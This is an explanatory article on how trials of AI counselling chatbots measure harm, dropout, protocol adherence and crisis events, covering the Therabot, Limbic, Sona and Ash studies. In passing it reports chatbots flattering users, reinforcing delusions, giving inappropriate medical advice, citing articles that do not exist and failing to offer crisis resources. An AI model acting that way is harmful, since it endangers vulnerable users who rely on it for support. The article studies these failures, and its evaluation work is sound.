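# Measuring harm, dropout and protocol adherence in trials of AI counselling

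## What does a trial of an AI counsellor try to find out?

An AI counsellor is a conversational program that people use, or researchers test, for psychological support or therapy. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 to imitate a psychotherapist. Many people now use such programs. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (Golden and Aboujaoude, 2026) cites a nationally representative survey from late 2025 in which 19.2% of American adolescents and young adults had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. It also cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people a week, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

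A trial of an AI counsellor mainly tests whether people who use it end up better off than similar people who do not. "Better off" usually means having fewer symptoms of depression or anxiety. Researchers can answer that question well and still learn very little about whether anyone ended up worse off, how many people dropped out, or whether the program did what its designers intended.

### Types of AI counsellor

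A rule-based counsellor follows fixed rules, decision trees or menus. The program matches keywords or classifies the user's intent, then picks a reply that a person wrote beforehand. Woebot, which its company launched in 2017 and closed in 2025, was the best-known example. Its designers could read every reply before any user did, so the main technical risk was that the program would misinterpret a user's message.

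A generative counsellor runs on a large language model (LLM), a system that composes each new reply from patterns in a large body of text. Because nobody can read the replies in advance, developers who build one for therapy add safeguards. They may train the model further on selected therapy transcripts, write standing instructions for it, or add a separate classifier that scans for crisis language. Therabot (Dartmouth College), Ash (Slingshot AI) and Limbic Care (Limbic) are counsellors of this type.

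General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also run on LLMs, but their makers built them for almost any task. People turn to them for support anyway, and some researchers have tested them in that role.

A chatbot's label does not always describe exactly what a trial tested. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, compared the scripted Woebot with a version that used an LLM. In the LLM version, software checked every message in both directions, so participants never dealt with the model directly. Clinicians monitored the chatbot's messages in the Therabot trial, but accounts differ on how. Golden and Aboujaoude write that clinicians reviewed each message before it reached the participant, whereas Olisaeloka and colleagues describe clinicians who supervised the replies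 and stepped in thirteen times to correct inappropriate content. On either account, the trial tested the chatbot together with its staff, so its results may not apply to the same chatbot alone.

### The vocabulary of a randomised trial

Random assignment means that chance decides who gets the counsellor. For *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (2026), McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues recruited 540 American adults with raised anxiety or depression scores and used software to assign them at random, in a 3:2 ratio, to Limbic Care or a digital workbook. The team, most of whom worked for Limbic, had earlier compared 147 British patients who had chosen to install the app with 93 who had never logged in. Those two groups differed by 0.8 points in how much their anxiety changed. But people who install a therapy app may be more motivated, or less ill,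 than people who ignore one, and statistical adjustment can't fully separate the app's effect from these differences. In the randomised trial, the researchers found no significant difference in anxiety between the app and workbook groups.

The control group is the group that does not get the counsellor, and what its members get instead affects what the trial can show. People in a waitlist control receive nothing until the study ends. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues used this design to test Therabot in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. The trial had 210 adults, 106 of whom got the chatbot, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). The Therabot users improved more than the waitlist group. But Golden and Aboujaoude point out that a waitlist cannot separate the effect of the treatment from the effect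 of expecting one and getting some attention.

An active control gives the comparison group a plausible alternative to the treatment being tested. In the Limbic trial, this was a workbook that taught the same exercises as the app, without the conversation. Anxiety on the GAD-7, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 21, fell by an average of 2.46 points among app users and 3.13 among workbook users. Without the workbook group, the app users' improvement would have looked like a success for the chatbot. The control group is just as useful for judging safety, because researchers need to know how often people fall ill, lose jobs or become more depressed without the app.

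An endpoint is an outcome that researchers define in advance and use to judge the intervention. McFadyen and colleagues named symptom change and engagement as their primary endpoints, and put adverse events (unfavourable occurrences of any cause) among the secondary ones. Researchers name endpoints beforehand because, with enough outcomes to choose from, one will look good by chance. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, registered eight comparisons across four questionnaires before their trial of ChatMind, a generative therapy app. Their best result, on depression, had a p-value of 0.006 taken alone and 0.046 after correction for the eight tests, only just under the customary limit of 0.05.

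In an intention-to-treat analysis, researchers analyse people in the group to which chance assigned them, whatever they went on to do. Kuta and colleagues assigned 44 people to ChatMind, and only 17 completed all nine sessions. An intention-to-treat analysis keeps all 44, while a per-protocol analysis keeps only those who completed the trial as planned. ChatMind did very slightly better than ChatGPT on depression when people were analysed by assigned group, but very slightly worse among completers. Neither difference was distinguishable from chance. Comparing only completers partly undoes the randomisation, because people who persist with an app that requires a promo code and a fixed session format may well differ from people who persist with ChatGPT.

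An event rate is the number of people who have an event in a stated period divided by the number who could have had it. In the Limbic trial, 37.0% of app users and 38.3% of workbook users reported at least one adverse event in six weeks.

A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms*, pooled earlier studies and found that rule-based chatbots improved depression by 0.27 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.51. The estimate for LLM-based chatbots was higher, at 0.41, but its interval ran from −0.73 to 1.55, which is compatible with anything from a substantial worsening to a very large benefit. The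 evidence of benefit is therefore stronger for rule-based chatbots, even though their estimate is lower.

### Trials with people, audits and simulations

Much of the research on LLM counsellors measures neither benefit nor harm. *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies published up to May 2025. Eighteen used automatic language metrics, such as word overlap with a reference answer, and none reported a registered randomised trial. Research on general-purpose models is similar. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) found 66 studies, of which 37 relied on written vignettes or simulations, 22 used existing records, and only 7 collected data as events unfolded.

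Randomised trials with people are the only one of the three methods that can show that a counsellor caused a change in its users. Researchers follow participants for weeks, ask them how they are, and compare them with a control group. Their findings depend on whom they admit and when they ask. McFadyen and colleagues asked about new adverse events once a week, and by the sixth week about 17% of participants were not answering. They also excluded anyone who reported being at risk of self-harm. Campellone and colleagues excluded people with a suicide plan or intent, or with an attempt in the previous twelve months, and Olisaeloka and colleagues found that five of the 21 studies they reviewed excluded people over suicidal thoughts. These exclusions are a reasonable way to protect volunteers, but they mean that the trials largely omit the people in most danger, who by OpenAI's figures are already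 using chatbots.

In an audit, researchers read past conversations between a deployed counsellor and its ordinary users, none of whom were screened out for being suicidal. For *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) sampled 20,000 sessions with Ash from September and December 2025. Four of the six authors work for Ash's maker. An LLM flagged sessions that might involve suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and clinicians read those that Ash's own safety classifier had not flagged. They found three conversations about self-harm in which the user received no crisis resources.

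An audit of this kind can show what a user typed and how the counsellor replied. It has no control group, and it cannot track how the user fares after the conversation. In one of those three cases, the user happened to leave feedback saying that the urge to cut had gone away after the chat. Without that feedback, the reviewers would have known that the counsellor gave no hotline number, but not how the user was afterwards.

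In a simulated trial, language models play the patients, and software generates their outcomes. Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, ran 369 sessions between six AI counsellors and 15 simulated patients with alcohol use disorder. Each patient had internal scores, such as hopelessness on a scale from 1 to 5, which the software updated during the conversation. Researchers can read these scores at any moment, which is impossible with human patients, and they can try an untested counsellor on a simulated suicidal patient without risking a life.

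Steenstra and colleagues argue that human testers who play patients cannot reveal harm that builds up over a course of therapy, because the conversation does not really affect them. This is a fair objection to role-play, but it also applies to simulated patients, whose despair is a number that changes by rules their designers chose. Stamatis and colleagues add that simulated users tend to be unrealistically agreeable, even when the newest models play them. A simulation's record of the counsellor's replies therefore deserves more trust than its record of what happens to the patients. If a counsellor endorses a simulated patient's delusion, the product really did give that reply. If 5% of simulated patients died, that figure would describe the simulation, and would be evidence about human users only to the extent that someone had checked the simulation's rules against human data.

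### Why a trial large enough for symptoms can be too small for harms

Before recruiting, researchers work out how many participants they need in order to have a good chance of detecting an effect, if there is one. They nearly always do this for symptoms, and symptoms make it cheap, because every participant who fills in a questionnaire contributes a score. Let *d* be the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores between people. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual significance level, a standard rule of thumb is

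people per group ≈ 16 / *d*²

A medium-sized effect of 0.5 needs 64 people per group, and an effect half as large needs 256.

Kuta and colleagues planned for a very large effect, 1.24, taken from a trial of therapy by humans. Their simulations showed that they needed 16 people per group, and they raised the minimum to 26 to allow for dropout. The effect they later estimated for depression was 0.47, for which the rule of thumb gives about 72 people per group. McFadyen and colleagues calculated that they needed 181 people to detect a difference in engagement and 392 to detect one in anxiety. They used the larger number and raised the target to 540 because they split people unevenly between groups. Campellone and colleagues, whose title lists safety first, enrolled 160 people for two weeks and did not choose that number to support any statistical comparison.

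None of these numbers was based on how common a serious harm might be. When a harm is rare, nearly all participants come to no harm, and researchers learn little about the risk from them. Suppose that one user in 1,000 comes to serious harm over six weeks. Among the 322 people who had the Limbic app, researchers would expect an average of about a third of a case, so they would most likely record none. If the app doubled that risk, they would still be more likely than not to record none. To detect the doubling reliably, they would need more than 20,000 people in each group.

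### Harm, dropout and adherence

Trials of AI counsellors measure harm, dropout and adherence as well as symptoms. Harm is what goes wrong for users during the trial. Dropout covers people who stop using the counsellor and people who stop answering the researchers' questions. These are often but not always the same people. Adherence is how closely the counsellor keeps to the therapy it is supposed to deliver and to the steps it is supposed to take in a crisis. Researchers usually report the three separately, although all three results can depend on the same few people.

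In an invented example, a participant in the third week of a six-week trial types that she cannot see the point of going on. The AI counsellor asks whether she is in immediate danger and gives her the number of a crisis line, as its protocol requires. She does not reply, never opens the app again and ignores the remaining surveys.

A rater gives the transcript full marks for adherence, and the researchers record the participant as a dropout, with no harm entered. She may have rung the number, got help and felt she no longer needed the app, or she may have found the reply canned and lost interest, or she may be in hospital or dead. The trial's records are identical in all three cases because the researchers could hear from her only through the app and the surveys.

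## What counts as harm, and how do trials look for it?

Trials differ in what they count as harm and in how hard they look for it. The woman in the invented example typed that she could not see the point of going on, and her trial recorded no harm. Under another trial's rules, the same episode might have counted as harm.

### Adverse events

An adverse event is anything bad that happens to a participant during a trial, whatever caused it. The idea comes from drug research, where the guidelines use the term "untoward medical occurrence". The definition is broad so that nobody has to decide the cause before recording an event, so the lists include many everyday problems. In *Unguided bibliotherapy and digital self-help interventions based on cognitive behavioural therapy*, a trial with socially anxious students, the most common adverse events were fever and colds.

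Regulators define a serious adverse event much more narrowly. *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* (2023), a systematic review, reports that British, American and international bodies all include death, disability, a hospital admission or a longer hospital stay, birth defects, and events that would have led to one of these if nobody had intervened. "Serious" therefore describes the outcome, so a participant who spends a week in despair at home has had a non-serious adverse event at most.

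An adverse event is device-related if someone judges that the product caused it or may have caused it. The term says "device" because regulators treat digital treatments as medical devices. *Cognitive–behavioural therapy smartphone app for low mood and worry management*, the protocol for a trial with female veterans, uses the term "adverse reaction" for an event that has a reasonable possibility of being related to the app.

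For events that are not serious, each team decides what to count as harm. The veterans' protocol uses the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression scale scored from 0 to 27. If a participant's answer about suicidal thoughts rises to "more than half the days" or "nearly every day", the researchers record an adverse event. The protocol *Evaluating 20-session augmented depression therapy for complex depression (ADepT+) versus usual care* treats suicidal thoughts and self-harm as symptoms of the illness under study, and its researchers count them as adverse events only when they lead to emergency support or medical attention. Both rules are defensible, since many people with severe depression already have suicidal thoughts when they join a trial. But if a participant thinks about suicide every day and reports it only on a questionnaire, the first trial could record an adverse event where the second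 would not.

### Side effects, malpractice and useful distress

Psychotherapy researchers also sort bad events by their supposed cause. *Adverse effects of psychotherapy*, a review protocol, defines an unwanted event as any bad event during or after treatment. The event is an adverse treatment reaction, or side effect, if a correctly applied treatment caused it, and a malpractice reaction if the therapist applied the treatment wrongly.

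Rozental, Kottorp and colleagues (2016), in *Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments*, argue that malpractice reflects an unethical therapist more than the treatment, and they criticise an older questionnaire for mixing the two. This distinction makes sense when thousands of therapists deliver the same therapy and a few behave badly, but less sense for an AI counsellor, where the therapist and the treatment are the same product. If the program gives one user dangerous medical advice, it may well give similar advice to others. A trial that set such replies aside as malpractice would leave out faults in the product it was testing.

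Side effects pose a different problem because some distress is part of how therapy works. In exposure therapy, a person with a phobia faces the thing they fear, and their anxiety rises before it falls. Rozental and colleagues point out that the patient may count this as a negative effect while the therapist expects it and may even welcome it. If a trial recorded every rise in anxiety as harm, a counsellor that avoided difficult subjects would look safer than one that treated the phobia. But excusing all distress as therapeutic would hide any real harm.

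Asking about negative effects repeatedly helps separate bad feelings that pass from those that last. *Schema therapy versus treatment as usual for outpatients with difficult-to-treat depression* describes a plan to do this at every assessment. Repeated measurement doesn't settle every case, because even a short period of distress can be dangerous.

### Deterioration

Deterioration means that a person's symptoms got worse by more than measurement error would explain. Questionnaire scores wobble: somebody whose depression has not changed may score 12 one week and 14 the next. Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax proposed the usual way of allowing for this in 1991. It needs the standard deviation (SD) of the scores and the questionnaire's reliability, *r*, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the questionnaire gives more consistent results. The smallest change that counts as reliable is

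1.96 × √2 × SD × √(1 − *r*)

If a depression scale has a standard deviation of 5 and a reliability of 0.84, the typical error in one score is 5 × √(1 − 0.84), or 2 points. A change involves two scores, each with its own error, so the typical error in a change is √2 × 2, or about 2.8 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a limit of about 5.5 points. Error alone would produce a larger change, in either direction, only 5% of the time. If the scale uses whole numbers, a participant has to get worse by at least 6 points to exceed that limit.

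Even if nobody's depression changed, measurement error alone would push about one person in 40 past a threshold of 5.5 points in the direction of worsening. On a scale from 0 to 27, like the PHQ-9, anyone who starts at 22 or above cannot get 6 points worse, so the formula cannot count the most depressed participants as having deteriorated. Going from no suicidal thoughts to having them nearly every day adds only 3 points to a PHQ-9 total, which the formula treats as no reliable change unless other symptoms also worsen. The suicide question therefore needs its own rule, as in the veterans' trial.

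Some participants will get worse in any trial. *No pain, no gain revisited* cites an estimate that 5 to 10% of adults in psychotherapy trials end treatment worse than they began, and notes that it is hard to know how many would have got worse anyway. Some were already declining when they joined, and others lost a job or a partner during the trial.

Comparison with a control group can show whether an intervention harmed participants as a group, and sometimes the treated group does worse. Rozental and colleagues cite the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which tried to help delinquent adolescents in the mid-twentieth century. The boys who got help were more likely to commit further crimes than the boys who did not.

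### Asking participants about negative effects

A symptom scale misses harms that are not symptoms, such as shame about being in treatment or a loss of faith that anything can help. Rozental and colleagues developed the Negative Effects Questionnaire to ask about these directly. It has 32 items in six groups: symptoms, quality of the treatment, dependency, stigma, hopelessness and failure. For each item, participants report whether it happened, how badly it affected them on a scale from 0 to 4, and whether the treatment or other circumstances probably caused it.

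The team tested a longer draft on 653 people in Sweden. Of these, 189 had just used a smartphone treatment for social anxiety, and the other 464 had responded to newspaper and radio coverage of negative effects in therapy. Overall, 38.4% said their treatment had made unpleasant memories resurface, 37.2% said it had caused more anxiety, and 14.9% said it had led them to think that it would be better not to exist and that they should take their own life. These figures show that asking directly can bring up many reports of negative effects, but they don't estimate how often therapy harms people, because most of the sample had come forward after hearing about the subject in the media.

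The questionnaire is not ideal for an AI counsellor. The draft had four items about internet treatment, including one on dissatisfaction with the interface, but Rozental and colleagues dropped them because the answers were only weakly related to answers on the other items. The alternatives are not much better. *Assessing the unwanted*, a review of nine instruments for negative effects of psychotherapy, found the evidence for them largely insufficient.

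Generative counsellors may also cause harms that no therapy questionnaire was written to detect. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) collected 119 articles, most of them about general-purpose or companion chatbots rather than products in trials. Three of the harms they describe are especially important for counselling.

Dependence is the most studied harm, with 36 articles. Users describe craving, withdrawal from other people and failed attempts to stop. Most of the studies survey users only once, often with scales adapted from research on smartphone or internet addiction, so they can't establish cause. One study that followed 3,843 adolescents found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse. Losing access to a chatbot can also cause distress. When the companion app Soulmate shut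 down, some of the 58 users researchers interviewed compared the loss to the death of a loved one. Ending access to an AI counsellor when a trial finishes could cause a milder form of this distress, and researchers will miss it if they send their last survey on the final day of access.

The evidence is thinnest on whether chatbots reinforce users' delusions. Six of seven articles on this are conceptual. In the seventh, researchers wrote messages from simulated users whose beliefs grew more delusional. The chatbots reinforced these beliefs to varying degrees, and did so more readily when the user only hinted at them.

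Sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to agree with its user, may be one reason why. Nine of the conceptual articles warn that it can validate delusional or self-destructive thinking, and some describe a loop in which the user's belief shapes the chatbot's replies, which then strengthen the belief. The worry may still be well founded, but Diel and colleagues found no research on how sycophancy affects users' symptoms, so for now a sycophantic reply is a fault in the program with unknown consequences for the user.

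Users are also badly placed to report this fault. Someone whose chatbot has confirmed that the neighbours are spying on them may be grateful, and will probably not tick a box for "negative effect".

### Waiting for reports, asking, and reading transcripts

Researchers can wait for participants to report problems, ask them at set times, or read their messages to the AI counsellor. They can count several times as many problems with one method as with another.

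Even in drug research, trials often collect harms passively, for example by waiting for patients to volunteer the information. *Analysis and reporting of adverse events in randomised controlled trials* examined 184 trial reports. In 114 of them the researchers mentioned some form of passive collection, and in the other 70 they gave no method. Passive collection can miss many reactions, especially mild ones. *Active monitoring vs. spontaneous reporting of antineoplastic drug–related adverse drug reactions* compared the two approaches in a Chinese hospital system, where active monitoring found 160 reactions to cancer drugs and spontaneous reporting found 50. The numbers were fairly close for severe reactions, at 20 and 15, but far apart for mild ones, at 95 and 15.

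So people report much of what is severe but leave out most of the rest. *How experiences become data* describes an earlier study with a similar finding, in which patients volunteered only the events that bothered them more, while a checklist also picked up others. Waiting for people to volunteer reports filters out minor events such as colds, but it could also miss severe harm in a trial of an app. Hospital staff will notice a patient's severe drug reaction, whereas a person who becomes suicidal while using an app at home has to write to the researchers, at a time when they may be least inclined to write to anyone.

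Asking participants about harm at set times solves part of this, and it treats both groups alike. In the Limbic trial, for example, app and workbook users received the same question every week. This method still relies on people answering and recognising a problem when they have one.

Reading transcripts avoids both difficulties. A reviewer can notice a suicidal remark that the user never mentioned in a survey, or see the program endorsing a delusion, but reviewers and software both miss some of these. Transcripts cover only what people type, though, and a control group without a chatbot has none, which biases the comparison of harms between groups.

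Suppose a trial has 100 people in each group, and 20 in each group have suicidal thoughts at some point. Staff read the chatbot group's conversations and find 10 of the 20. In the control group, 2 of the 20 write to tell the research team. The trial report would show 10 cases in the chatbot group and 2 in the control group, even though the chatbot did not change how many people had suicidal thoughts.

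Researchers in the augmented depression therapy trial expect to record more adverse events in the therapy group simply because staff will see those participants more often. They therefore plan to pay particular attention to events that seem related to the therapy or to taking part in the study. This removes a lot of noise from the count, but it makes the result depend on someone's judgement about what caused each event. Therapy-related events also have no comparison group, because people who get no therapy cannot have them.

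### Who decides whether the counsellor caused it

On the Negative Effects Questionnaire, the participant judges whether an event was related to treatment. Rozental and colleagues also describe a checklist, the UE-ATR, on which the therapist rates each event on five steps from unrelated to related. A trial of an AI counsellor has no therapist to fill it in. In many trials, the principal investigator or a committee makes the judgement.

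A committee's judgement about what caused an adverse event can be hard for readers to check. In *Behavioural therapy for inter-episode bipolar symptoms*, a study of 12 people with no separate control group, eight participants reported 35 adverse events, including two psychiatric admissions. The steering committee judged that therapy had caused none of the events. This may be right, since people with bipolar disorder go into hospital for many reasons, but readers have only the committee's judgement to rely on.

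*Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions* (2023) explains why it is harder to judge whether a treatment caused a harm in these trials than in drug trials. The judgment requires a plausible chain of events from the treatment to the harm, and researchers understand those chains better for drugs. If a patient gets a rash two hours after a first dose, the drug is the likely cause. If someone's depression gets worse in the fifth week of talking to a chatbot, the cause might be the chatbot, the illness, a divorce, or losing touch with friends because the chatbot was easier company.

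The people who judge adverse events often know which treatment each participant received. *Measurement of Adverse Events in Studies of Digital Health Interventions for Psychosis* found that in trials of standalone digital treatments, a project manager or another staff member who knew the group assignments did most of the monitoring. Someone who hopes the product works, and knows that a participant was using it, may attribute an adverse event to something else.

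In a randomised trial, researchers can look for harm without judging what caused each adverse event. If they look equally hard in both groups, they can compare the total number of events, whether or not those events are related to the treatment. *Digital Therapeutics for People with Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders* reports a trial of the digital therapy SlowMo with 25 serious adverse events in the treated group and 26 under usual care, totals that give no sign of extra harm. The investigators did attribute one event definitely to taking part in the trial, and it happened in the usual-care group, so research procedures can do harm even without the treatment. When researchers compare only totals, a few harms from the product can go unnoticed among dozens of unrelated events, so a good trial also examines individual cases closely.

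### How often trials look

Most trials of mental health apps do not report on adverse events. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (Linardon, Fuller-Tyszkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) identified 171 clinical trials of such apps, of which only 55 reported on adverse events. Trials with schizophrenia patients were more likely to do so. The 2023 registry review found similar underreporting in 23 digital trials. Six reported adverse events in their main results, seven reported that there had been none, and two said the question was not applicable. In some trials that reported no adverse events, participants gave reasons for dropping out that would have qualified as adverse events, a few of them serious.

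Linardon and colleagues could still pool deterioration rates. Across 13 groups of app users, an estimated 6.7% got worse (95% confidence interval 4.3% to 10.1%). The rate varied between groups by much more than chance would produce, so 6.7% is an average, and the rate in any one group may be quite different.

They also compared app users with controls, using an odds ratio. The odds of deterioration are the number of people who got worse divided by the number who did not, and the odds ratio is the app group's odds divided by the control group's. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means less deterioration with an app. Their estimate was 0.79, with an interval from 0.62 to 1.01. If 6.7% of app users deteriorate, an odds ratio of 0.79 means that about 8.3% of controls do, and the ends of the interval correspond to about 10.4% and 6.6% of controls. The difference was not statistically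 significant, because the interval includes 1. But nearly all of the interval is below 1, which makes it unlikely that these apps made more people worse on average.

This is the most reassuring number in the literature, but it comes only from trials that reported deterioration, and their teams may have been more careful in other ways too. It also covers mental health apps in general. Linardon and colleagues searched in May 2024, before the first trial of a generative therapy chatbot had appeared, and a finding about scripted exercises and mood diaries is weak evidence about a program that generates its own replies.

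The record is worse for generative counsellors. None of the 21 studies that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed in 2026 explicitly defined an adverse event, and only two, the trial of Woebot's generative version and the Therabot trial, described a formal process for monitoring adverse events. None used a validated instrument for harms specific to generative AI, such as invented facts or failed responses to a crisis. Some problems still emerged, including one chatbot that cited articles that did not exist and another that answered simulated suicidal messages with generic reassurance. Olisaeloka and colleagues conclude that crises and safety failures most likely went undetected in these studies.

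### The Therabot trial

Heinz and colleagues recruited their 210 participants through advertisements on Meta's platforms. At the start, 142 had major depression, 116 had generalised anxiety disorder and 89 were at high risk of an eating disorder, with many people in more than one category. The researchers gave Therabot to 106 people and put the other 104 on a waitlist to get it after eight weeks, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). The app prompted its users every day for the first four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for the next four.

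The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, a research centre at Dartmouth, reports that 95% of the Therabot group interacted with the chatbot, sending 260 messages on average. After four weeks, PHQ-9 depression scores had fallen by an average of 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 on the waitlist. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.93 and 4.22. Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more in the Therabot group. Seven people withdrew or were lost to follow-up over the eight weeks, which is very few for an app trial.

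The National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a commentary on the trial for clinicians, explains that trained staff checked all of Therabot's replies after it had sent them. If a reply was inappropriate, they contacted the participant to correct it. Participants therefore read the chatbot's mistakes before staff corrected them. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as those giving medical advice.

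Those 13 corrections come from roughly 26,000 user messages. If Therabot answered each message once, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000, which is a low rate provided the reviewers caught most of the bad replies. This rate measures the program's errors and doesn't show whether any of the 13 replies hurt anyone. Olisaeloka and colleagues list these replies among the trial's adverse events, although by the usual definition bad advice is an adverse event only if something bad then happens to the participant. The 15 safety interventions concern people in trouble, but the figure counts staff actions, so it could include one person several times during a long crisis and miss someone who never mentioned their suicidal thoughts to Therabot.

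The waitlist group has no comparable count of corrections or safety concerns. Its 104 members had no chatbot to give them bad advice, so a count of zero corrections would be true by design. The number of safety concerns is unknown. Waitlist members had the same kinds of illness and were improving more slowly, so some of them very likely had suicidal thoughts during those eight weeks, but staff had no Therabot conversations in which to spot them. The researchers planned equal contact with the two groups where possible, according to National Elf Service, but that contact could not replace the missing transcripts. Comparing 15 interventions with none would make the chatbot look dangerous, but there is also no basis for calling 15 a small number, because nobody knows how many interventions the waitlist group would have prompted under the same monitoring.

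The Center and the commentary give no tally of adverse events for either group, but both groups filled in the same depression questionnaire, so their scores could be compared fairly. If individual changes followed a bell curve around the four-week averages, with the reported standard deviations of 6.12 and 6.03, about 3% of Therabot users and 9% of the waitlist would have got worse by 6 points or more. These percentages are calculated from the assumed curve and are not counts of people. If Therabot had made two or three users much worse while helping the rest, the averages would hardly have changed, and this calculation would have missed those users. A safety analysis needs to find them by checking each participant's scores and counting how many rose in each group.

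## What is a crisis event, and how are missed ones counted?

A crisis event is a moment when a user expresses imminent danger to self or others, or loses touch with reality. Few studies count exactly that. In the Therabot trial, researchers counted staff interventions. Other studies count worrying messages, automatic alerts or clinicians' assessments. If an abstract mentions only "crises", readers can't tell which of these was counted.

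### Disclosures, alerts, confirmed crises and harm

A disclosure is anything a user says, in conversation or on a questionnaire, that suggests risk. A detector produces an alert when it classifies an answer or a conversation as risky. A crisis is clinician-confirmed when a clinician has assessed the person or read the conversation and agrees. Actual harm means self-harm, a suicide attempt or death, and researchers often use emergency hospital care as a rough substitute for it.

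These counts can differ widely for the same people. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) followed 650 American adults with at least mild symptoms who used Sona, a generative counsellor, for 30 days. A participant set off an alert by reporting any suicidal thoughts on the PHQ-9, or by typing or saying something to Sona that an LLM classified as a sign of danger. 172 people (26.5%) set off 284 alerts, 234 through the questionnaire and 50 in conversation.

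Clinicians tried to contact everyone who set off an alert, and completed 71 assessments with 53 people. In 30 assessments, they found no risk. In another 40, they found recent suicidal thoughts or a past attempt, but no current suicidal thoughts. In the remaining assessment, the person had current suicidal thoughts and a concrete plan. The clinician called the county crisis service, and police visited. The person denied any intent and did not go to an emergency department. The study's crisis rate could therefore be 26.5%, 1 in 650, or zero, depending on whether a crisis means setting off an alert, having current suicidal thoughts and a plan, or going to an emergency department.

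The low figures depend partly on whom clinicians could reach. They never reached 99 of the 172 people, so they could neither confirm nor rule out a crisis in any of them. They also nearly missed the only acute case the study reported. That person set off an alert at the start but did not respond to calls, emails or texts. Clinicians made contact only after a second questionnaire a month later set off another alert and the person answered a text message.

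### What a higher count can mean

If false alarms are left aside, the number of people who set off an alert is roughly

people at risk × share who disclose it × share of disclosures that the detector catches

Suppose 40 users of an AI counsellor have suicidal thoughts, half of them mention it, and the detector catches half of those disclosures, so it flags 10 people. The count would rise to 20 if 80 users had suicidal thoughts, if all 40 mentioned them, or if the detector caught every disclosure. It is bad if more users have suicidal thoughts, but probably good if more of them disclose those thoughts, because disclosure takes some trust in the counsellor. A better detector raises the count without any change in the users.

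In the Sona study, 13% of an earlier group of participants reported suicidal thoughts at the start, compared with 20.5% of a later group. The researchers had changed the entry rules in between to admit only people with symptoms. They also warned participants that a clinician might call if their answers raised concern, and Glasner and colleagues think this may have led some people to hide suicidal thoughts. If so, an AI counsellor without clinician follow-up might record more disclosures from equally suicidal users and look more dangerous than Sona.

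Researchers can partly separate these explanations by giving every participant the same questionnaire on the same dates, outside the app, and running one unchanged detector over all the transcripts. If two groups report suicidal thoughts equally often on the questionnaire but one group mentions them to its counsellor more often, the difference probably comes from how the counsellor asks or how much people trust it.

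### How often an alert is right

A detector's sensitivity is the share of real crises that it flags. Its specificity is the share of non-crises that it does not flag. Its positive predictive value is the share of its alerts that are real crises, which depends heavily on how common crises are.

If a detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity screens 10,000 conversations, and 100 of them (1%) contain a crisis, it will catch 95 of the crises. It will also raise a false alarm in 5% of the other 9,900 conversations, which is 495. About 16% of its 590 alerts will therefore be correct. If 10% of the conversations contained a crisis, about 68% of the same detector's alerts would be correct.

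Developers often test detectors on sets of messages with a far higher proportion of crises than any app would see. *Training an AI Chatbot to Manage Health in Underserved Populations* describes a test on 178 messages, of which 104 were crises. The detector caught 83% of these, and 98% of its alerts were right. If only 1% of messages were crises, a detector with the same sensitivity and specificity would be right in fewer than a quarter of its alerts.

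Results from live services are closer to the calculation. *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* compares an AI detector with human moderators, who judged that about 8% of cases involved suicidal thoughts. The detector had 87.5% sensitivity and 90.5% specificity, and 46% of its alerts matched the moderators' judgement. These figures may overstate the detector's accuracy, because its alerts were meant to help the moderators decide.

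A false alarm that sends a transcript to a clinician wastes only the clinician's time, so it matters less than one that makes the software act on the user directly. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, a systematic review, cites a study in which safety features harmed users by ending therapeutic conversations at critical moments.

### The audit of 20,000 Ash conversations

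Ash, developed by Slingshot AI, has two ways of responding to a crisis. The conversational model can suggest crisis resources, such as 988, the American suicide and crisis line. A separate safety classifier checks the user's messages and can show a banner with similar resources. In a January 2026 audit, Stamatis and colleagues looked for conversations in which both had failed. Slingshot AI employs four of the six authors and helped to fund a fifth author's research. The transcripts are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the review.

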